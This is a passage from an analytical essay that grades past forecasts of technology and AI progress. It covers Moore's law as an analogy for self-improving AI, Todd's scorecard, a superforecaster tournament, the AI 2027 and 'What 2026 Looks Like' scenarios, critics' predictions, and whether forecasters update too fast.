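The solar forecasts and the four AI forecasts suggest that people may expect complete autonomous systems too early and measurable gains in cost or performance too late. A plausible reason is that a self-driving car has to handle every situation on the road, so one unsolved problem can delay it for years. The price of a solar panel falls through many small improvements, and if one fails, others make up for it.

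The evidence for the second half is weak. Nuclear costs are measurable, yet forecasters were much too optimistic about them. Kurzweil was too optimistic about computer performance because he expected its growth to keep accelerating, even though engineers already knew that chips would soon face serious physical problems. By contrast, *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) found that *MIT Technology Review* did poorly at choosing which breakthroughs would matter, and suggested that watching steady improvements in chips and similar components would have worked better.

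The first half of the claim is better supported, but it should be worded more narrowly. AlphaGo was a complete system and arrived earlier than forecast, probably because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. The systems that arrived late mostly had to work in the open world or replace an entire occupation. Even this pattern comes from a handful of famous cases, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about autonomous and robotic technologies were more accurate than most.

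If the pattern holds, it affects TED-AI more than anything else in the November forecasts, because TED-AI has to match top experts at virtually everything. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is an intermediate case, because it has to do one whole job, but one done mostly on computers. The pattern gives no reason to expect progress on benchmarks to slow.

The size of the error matters as well as its direction. If today's forecasters were as wrong as Simon and Newell were about chess, everything would take four times as long as they expect. SAR that was forecast for a year from now would arrive in about four years, around the end of 2030. That would be a large error for anyone planning for 2027, but SAR would still have arrived sooner than most people surveyed before 2020 expected.

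### Which past cases resemble AI that improves AI?

Forecasters have predicted self-accelerating progress before. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler wrote that "technology feeds on itself" and expected growth in population, wealth and the speed of travel to continue or accelerate. Luu points out that several of these trends were about to stop. In 2001, Kurzweil made a similar argument about medicine, claiming that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year annually. The actual annual gains were about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

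Both men applied the loop to everything and barely examined how it worked. Economic models of a software intelligence explosion specify how much each improvement helps to produce the next, and researchers can try to measure that effect. This makes the modern argument easier to disprove, though its key numbers are still uncertain.

Computer chips are a closer comparison, because engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips. This loop produced fast exponential growth for half a century, but no explosion. Farmer and Lafond mention evidence that computing improved faster than exponentially over longer periods, which included several changes of underlying technology.

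But people still did the research, and the industry needed more and more of them. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) estimates that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, or a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, with a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count.

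In Forethought's models, progress accelerates above a threshold of one doubling if the technology does all of its own research. Chips were well above that threshold, but they never did their own research, and larger budgets and better factories also contributed to those doublings. The steady pace of Moore's law is therefore weak evidence that automated AI research would settle into a steady pace too.

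## How have recent forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Since 2020, people have made enough dated forecasts about AI for others to start grading them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with events over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, greatly underestimated the speed of progress, as did the general public. AI experts underestimated it somewhat. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated it, and Todd thinks they did so only slightly.

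Graders who picked other questions got less one-sided results. Forecasters have often underestimated test scores and revenue, and have often overestimated how dramatically governments and the public would react to AI.

### Todd's scorecard

| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
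| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
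| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were bolder than most but still too low, which he blames on two mistakes. First, he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. Second, he thought in percentage points, although steady progress tends to multiply scores while they are low. A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%.

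The timing of the review favours its conclusion. A forecast for the end of 2026 proves too slow as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but it can't prove too fast until the year ends. In October, Todd could therefore count many of the forecasts that were too low and hardly any that were too high. He mentions one that may turn out too high, his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue. But this bias can't explain the size of the errors, since AI beat his FrontierMath forecast a full year early.

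The choice of questions matters too. Four of the six rows concern mathematics or programming. Todd chose these questions because forecasting panels need clear answers, not to flatter AI. But AI companies also need clear answers for training, so such panels will tend to ask about the things AI is improving at fastest.

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months takes six to 18 months. He considers that a small error, but 18 months is three times as long as six. For longer forecasts, it matters a lot whether the delay stays under about a year or grows in proportion to the forecast. If a leader expects something in three years, a delay of up to a year means it takes at most four, but if it can take three times as long as predicted, it could take nine.

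Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By August 2026, five of its 12 forecasts had a verdict, and only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. Loud predictions are usually bold, so this method favours the opposite conclusion to Todd's.

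Amodei's forecast also fits Todd's rule fairly well. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, though Anthropic is only one company, and an unusually enthusiastic one. The ledger also counts Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. That is debatable, because Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own similar prediction, that AIs would "function more like employees" that year, to be fairly accurate.

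### Test scores and revenue

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity that included questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
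| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four failures are correlated because they all depended on how fast language models would improve. A forecaster who misjudged that would probably do badly on all four. The experts' forecasts are also better than they look, because when a question divides the possible scores into several ranges, even a good forecaster will give the right range a probability well below 100%.

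Over all 38 questions with known answers, which covered energy and weapons as well as AI, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts. But individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either.

One of the most detailed AI forecasts of 2020 went wrong because it underestimated how fast software efficiency would improve. In it, Cotra estimated when AI would become transformative by comparing the computing power needed to train it with that of the human brain. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, which a reader quotes beneath Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she expected software efficiency to improve by 30% a year, and it improved by 200%. Over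 five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold improvement. Her figure came mainly from research on an image-recognition task that had become easy, where researchers had already found most of the simple improvements.

Forecasters who expected fast progress overestimated it in 2025. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to an AI Digest survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, expected 88% by December, but the result was 81%. *2025 in AI predictions* records another forecaster who expected 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions in many subjects, but the best model scored about 37%.

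Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than almost everyone forecast. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected about half the revenue that the leading companies had at the end of 2025. Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, found that her forecasts for 2025 had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Even *AI 2027* projected revenue of only $38 billion a year for its leading company by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

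In 2025, customers' spending on AI beat expectations while some test scores fell short, which weighs against the common complaint that AI keeps getting better at tests without becoming more useful. The pattern was different in an earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

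Errors in forecasts of test scores changed direction again in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra writes that she made new predictions in January and that her forecast for time horizons already seemed too low by early March. She later thought her prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year had also proved wrong, but a closer look made this less clear.

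### Two scenarios by the same author

Kokotajlo wrote his first scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades its predictions for the first three years.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The accuracy of the predictions in "What 2026 Looks Like" fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last. Graders disagree about some of the predictions. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* lists the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the essay's most impressive. Collier (2026) counts it as a miss in an interview with Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, because companies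 did train some bigger models that year.

The essay was most accurate about the order in which the technology would develop. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, and chatbots to start writing "notes to self" before answering. He then expected developers to connect many chatbots into what he called bureaucracies, now known as agent frameworks. He underestimated how many people would use chatbots, expecting hundreds of millions to talk to them regularly by 2026.

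Kokotajlo expected companies to teach language models to act as agents by training them on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. He also expected the chip shortage to ease by 2024, and admits that he overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. He predicted that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives. He says he "basically missed" on propaganda, though he isn't sure how much of it goes unnoticed.

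The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, compares how far each measure has moved with how far the scenario said it would have moved by then. It put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in February 2026 and at 70 to 90% in August. Part of that increase could come from a change in method, because in August the group stopped counting its predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025, including its big miss on SWE-bench, and for computing power in late 2025.

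In the scenario, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 90% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after 36 months, in spring 2028, and at 70%, after 46 months, in early 2029. This calculation assumes that every part of the scenario is equally hard to predict. But almost everything the authors have graded so far comes from before the takeoff, where they mostly had to extend existing trends. The part that critics find implausible can't be graded yet.

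A forecast of time horizons can match the measure but still be wrong about the ability it is meant to measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the version of their model behind the scenario. But Naam compared the scenario with agents' success on real work inside OpenAI and found a gap of more than a hundredfold.

### Research automation

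Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research are hard to grade because the measurements are so uncertain. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February and again in August, its authors judged that reality was behind the scenario, mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Going from behind in August to five months ahead in November would have required more than eight months of the scenario's progress in under three months, so much of the change probably came from revised estimates.

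Greenblatt made a similar reversal. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough. He also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he changed his forecast for 2026 to "a decent amount faster", partly because he had underestimated what AI could do on very large programming jobs with the right tools.

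Anthropic's prediction of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by early 2027 comes due soon. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt proposes that for the prediction to count as correct, AI should at least be able to do virtually all AI research by the start of July 2027. He expected the prediction to fail.

### The critics' record

The clearest forecasting error by a prominent critic was about mathematics. In July 2025, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt forecast the kind of progress that AI made in 2026, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given such progress only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But anyone who thinks AI gains most where answers are easy to check had good reason to expect it to do well at mathematics, so the error doesn't count against everyone who doubts a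 fast takeoff.

Andrej Karpathy, a programmer and AI researcher, changed his mind about AI agents within two months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 he said agents didn't work and would need another decade. By December, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. His October judgement described the agents he had used, but it poorly predicted how well even the next model would work.

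Patel's forecast has shifted further, but more slowly. In June 2025, Patel (2025) argued that AI's inability to keep learning on the job was a huge bottleneck, which he expected companies to solve gradually. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was still "moderately bearish in the short term" and expected AGI in the next decade or two. He reasoned that companies wouldn't be paying to train AI on each skill separately if it were close to learning as people do. According to Mowshowitz, by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

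Patel seems to have been right about the obstacle to AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast that a small GPT-4-level model would soon learn continuously, and companies still buy thousands of training exercises for particular skills. But he later judged that he had been wrong about how long the obstacle would hold AI back.

The pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist was also partly right about Cotra's 2020 report. He correctly argued that its apparently complicated model depended on one or two uncertain numbers. But he focused on the future of Moore's law and gave the pace of software improvement only as a secondary example, and software turned out to be the source of the largest error.

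FutureSearch, which helped with *AI 2027* but expected a much slower takeoff, argued that if Anthropic were the company focused on speeding up its own research, it would probably slow down at dangerous levels of ability because it is cautious. METR has since found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed. The company hasn't slowed down so far, though that doesn't settle whether it would later.

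Most other predictions by critics can't be checked yet. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about 2027 has a year to run, and Erdil's median date for automating remote work is about 2045. Critics who predict distant dates can't be proved wrong soon, which was also true of many earlier forecasters of human-level AI.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) runs a greater risk of being proved wrong, because it registers predictions that can be checked at the end of 2027. One is that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". After METR's report, whether that prediction proves correct may depend on how "meaningfully" is defined. AI now helps to improve AI at Anthropic, but people still direct the research.

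### Does a good record carry over to the wider economy?

Nearly all these forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and they were right. Kokotajlo predicted this in 2021, and Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Because both sides got this right, it doesn't help readers decide whom to believe about the 2030s, when their forecasts differ enormously.

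The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. There is no sign so far that better forecasters are more or less worried about these risks, though luck affects scores on 38 questions and could hide a modest link.

The same tournament is a warning against assuming that people who underestimate AI will underestimate every technology. Forecasters were much too optimistic about climate technology:

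| In 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate about AI benchmarks but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, so their better results on AI could reflect optimism about their own fields as much as better knowledge.

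Many of the worst misses in the detailed scenarios were about what people and institutions would do. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay overestimated AI propaganda. He and his co-authors say their biggest error in *AI 2027* was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. *AI 2027* also expected China to have merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. That prediction depended largely on what companies would choose to release.

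Collier suggests that people with short timelines also underestimate how long physical work takes, and cites the chip factories. Kokotajlo calls this a myth. He says he never predicted robots everywhere, and that AI has spread through society slightly faster than he expected in 2021. Both points are fair, but they concern different things, since hundreds of millions of people could start using a chatbot without anyone building a factory or reorganising a firm. A good record of predicting how AI will develop and how many people will try it is therefore useful evidence about the first clock, and perhaps the second, but much weaker evidence about the third.

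### Did people change their minds too fast?

Tadepalli argues that people are revising their views too quickly and calls their reactions to METR's report "suspiciously asymmetric". Some people wrote that the results made them feel physically ill. His reasons for caution include OpenAI's staff survey and Google's recovery.

The record of the past two years only partly supports this charge. In 2025, many of the same people moved their dates later, including Greenblatt and the *AI 2027* authors. One reason, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, is that people had hoped training on mathematics and coding would carry over to messier work, and grew less excited as the year went on. When Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their timelines in April 2026, they reminded readers that they had promised to update in both directions.

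Moving in both directions doesn't prove that each move was the right size. Probabilities allow a rough check. If a forecaster starts by giving an event probability *p* and responds correctly to the evidence until the outcome is known, the squares of all the changes should add up, on average, to

*p*(1 − *p*).

One test of a forecaster is to square each change in the probability they give an event, then add up the squares. If they update rationally, the total by the time the outcome is known should average p(1 − p), where p is their starting probability. For a starting probability of 30%, that is 0.21. Someone who went from 30% to 10%, then 50%, 20% and 60% would already have a total of 0.45. A single high total could be bad luck, but a forecaster with high totals on many different questions is overreacting to news. This check is hard to run on AI forecasters, because most of them publish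 dates for milestones whose definitions change, instead of repeated probabilities for one fixed event.

Mowshowitz thinks many of November's updates were months late, but he also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as a real possibility. To an observer, a late correction looks the same as an overreaction, because in both cases the forecast jumps on a single day.

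METR's report should change some forecasts more than others. Davidson moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. There is even less reason to change the forecast date for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), since METR looked only at AI research.
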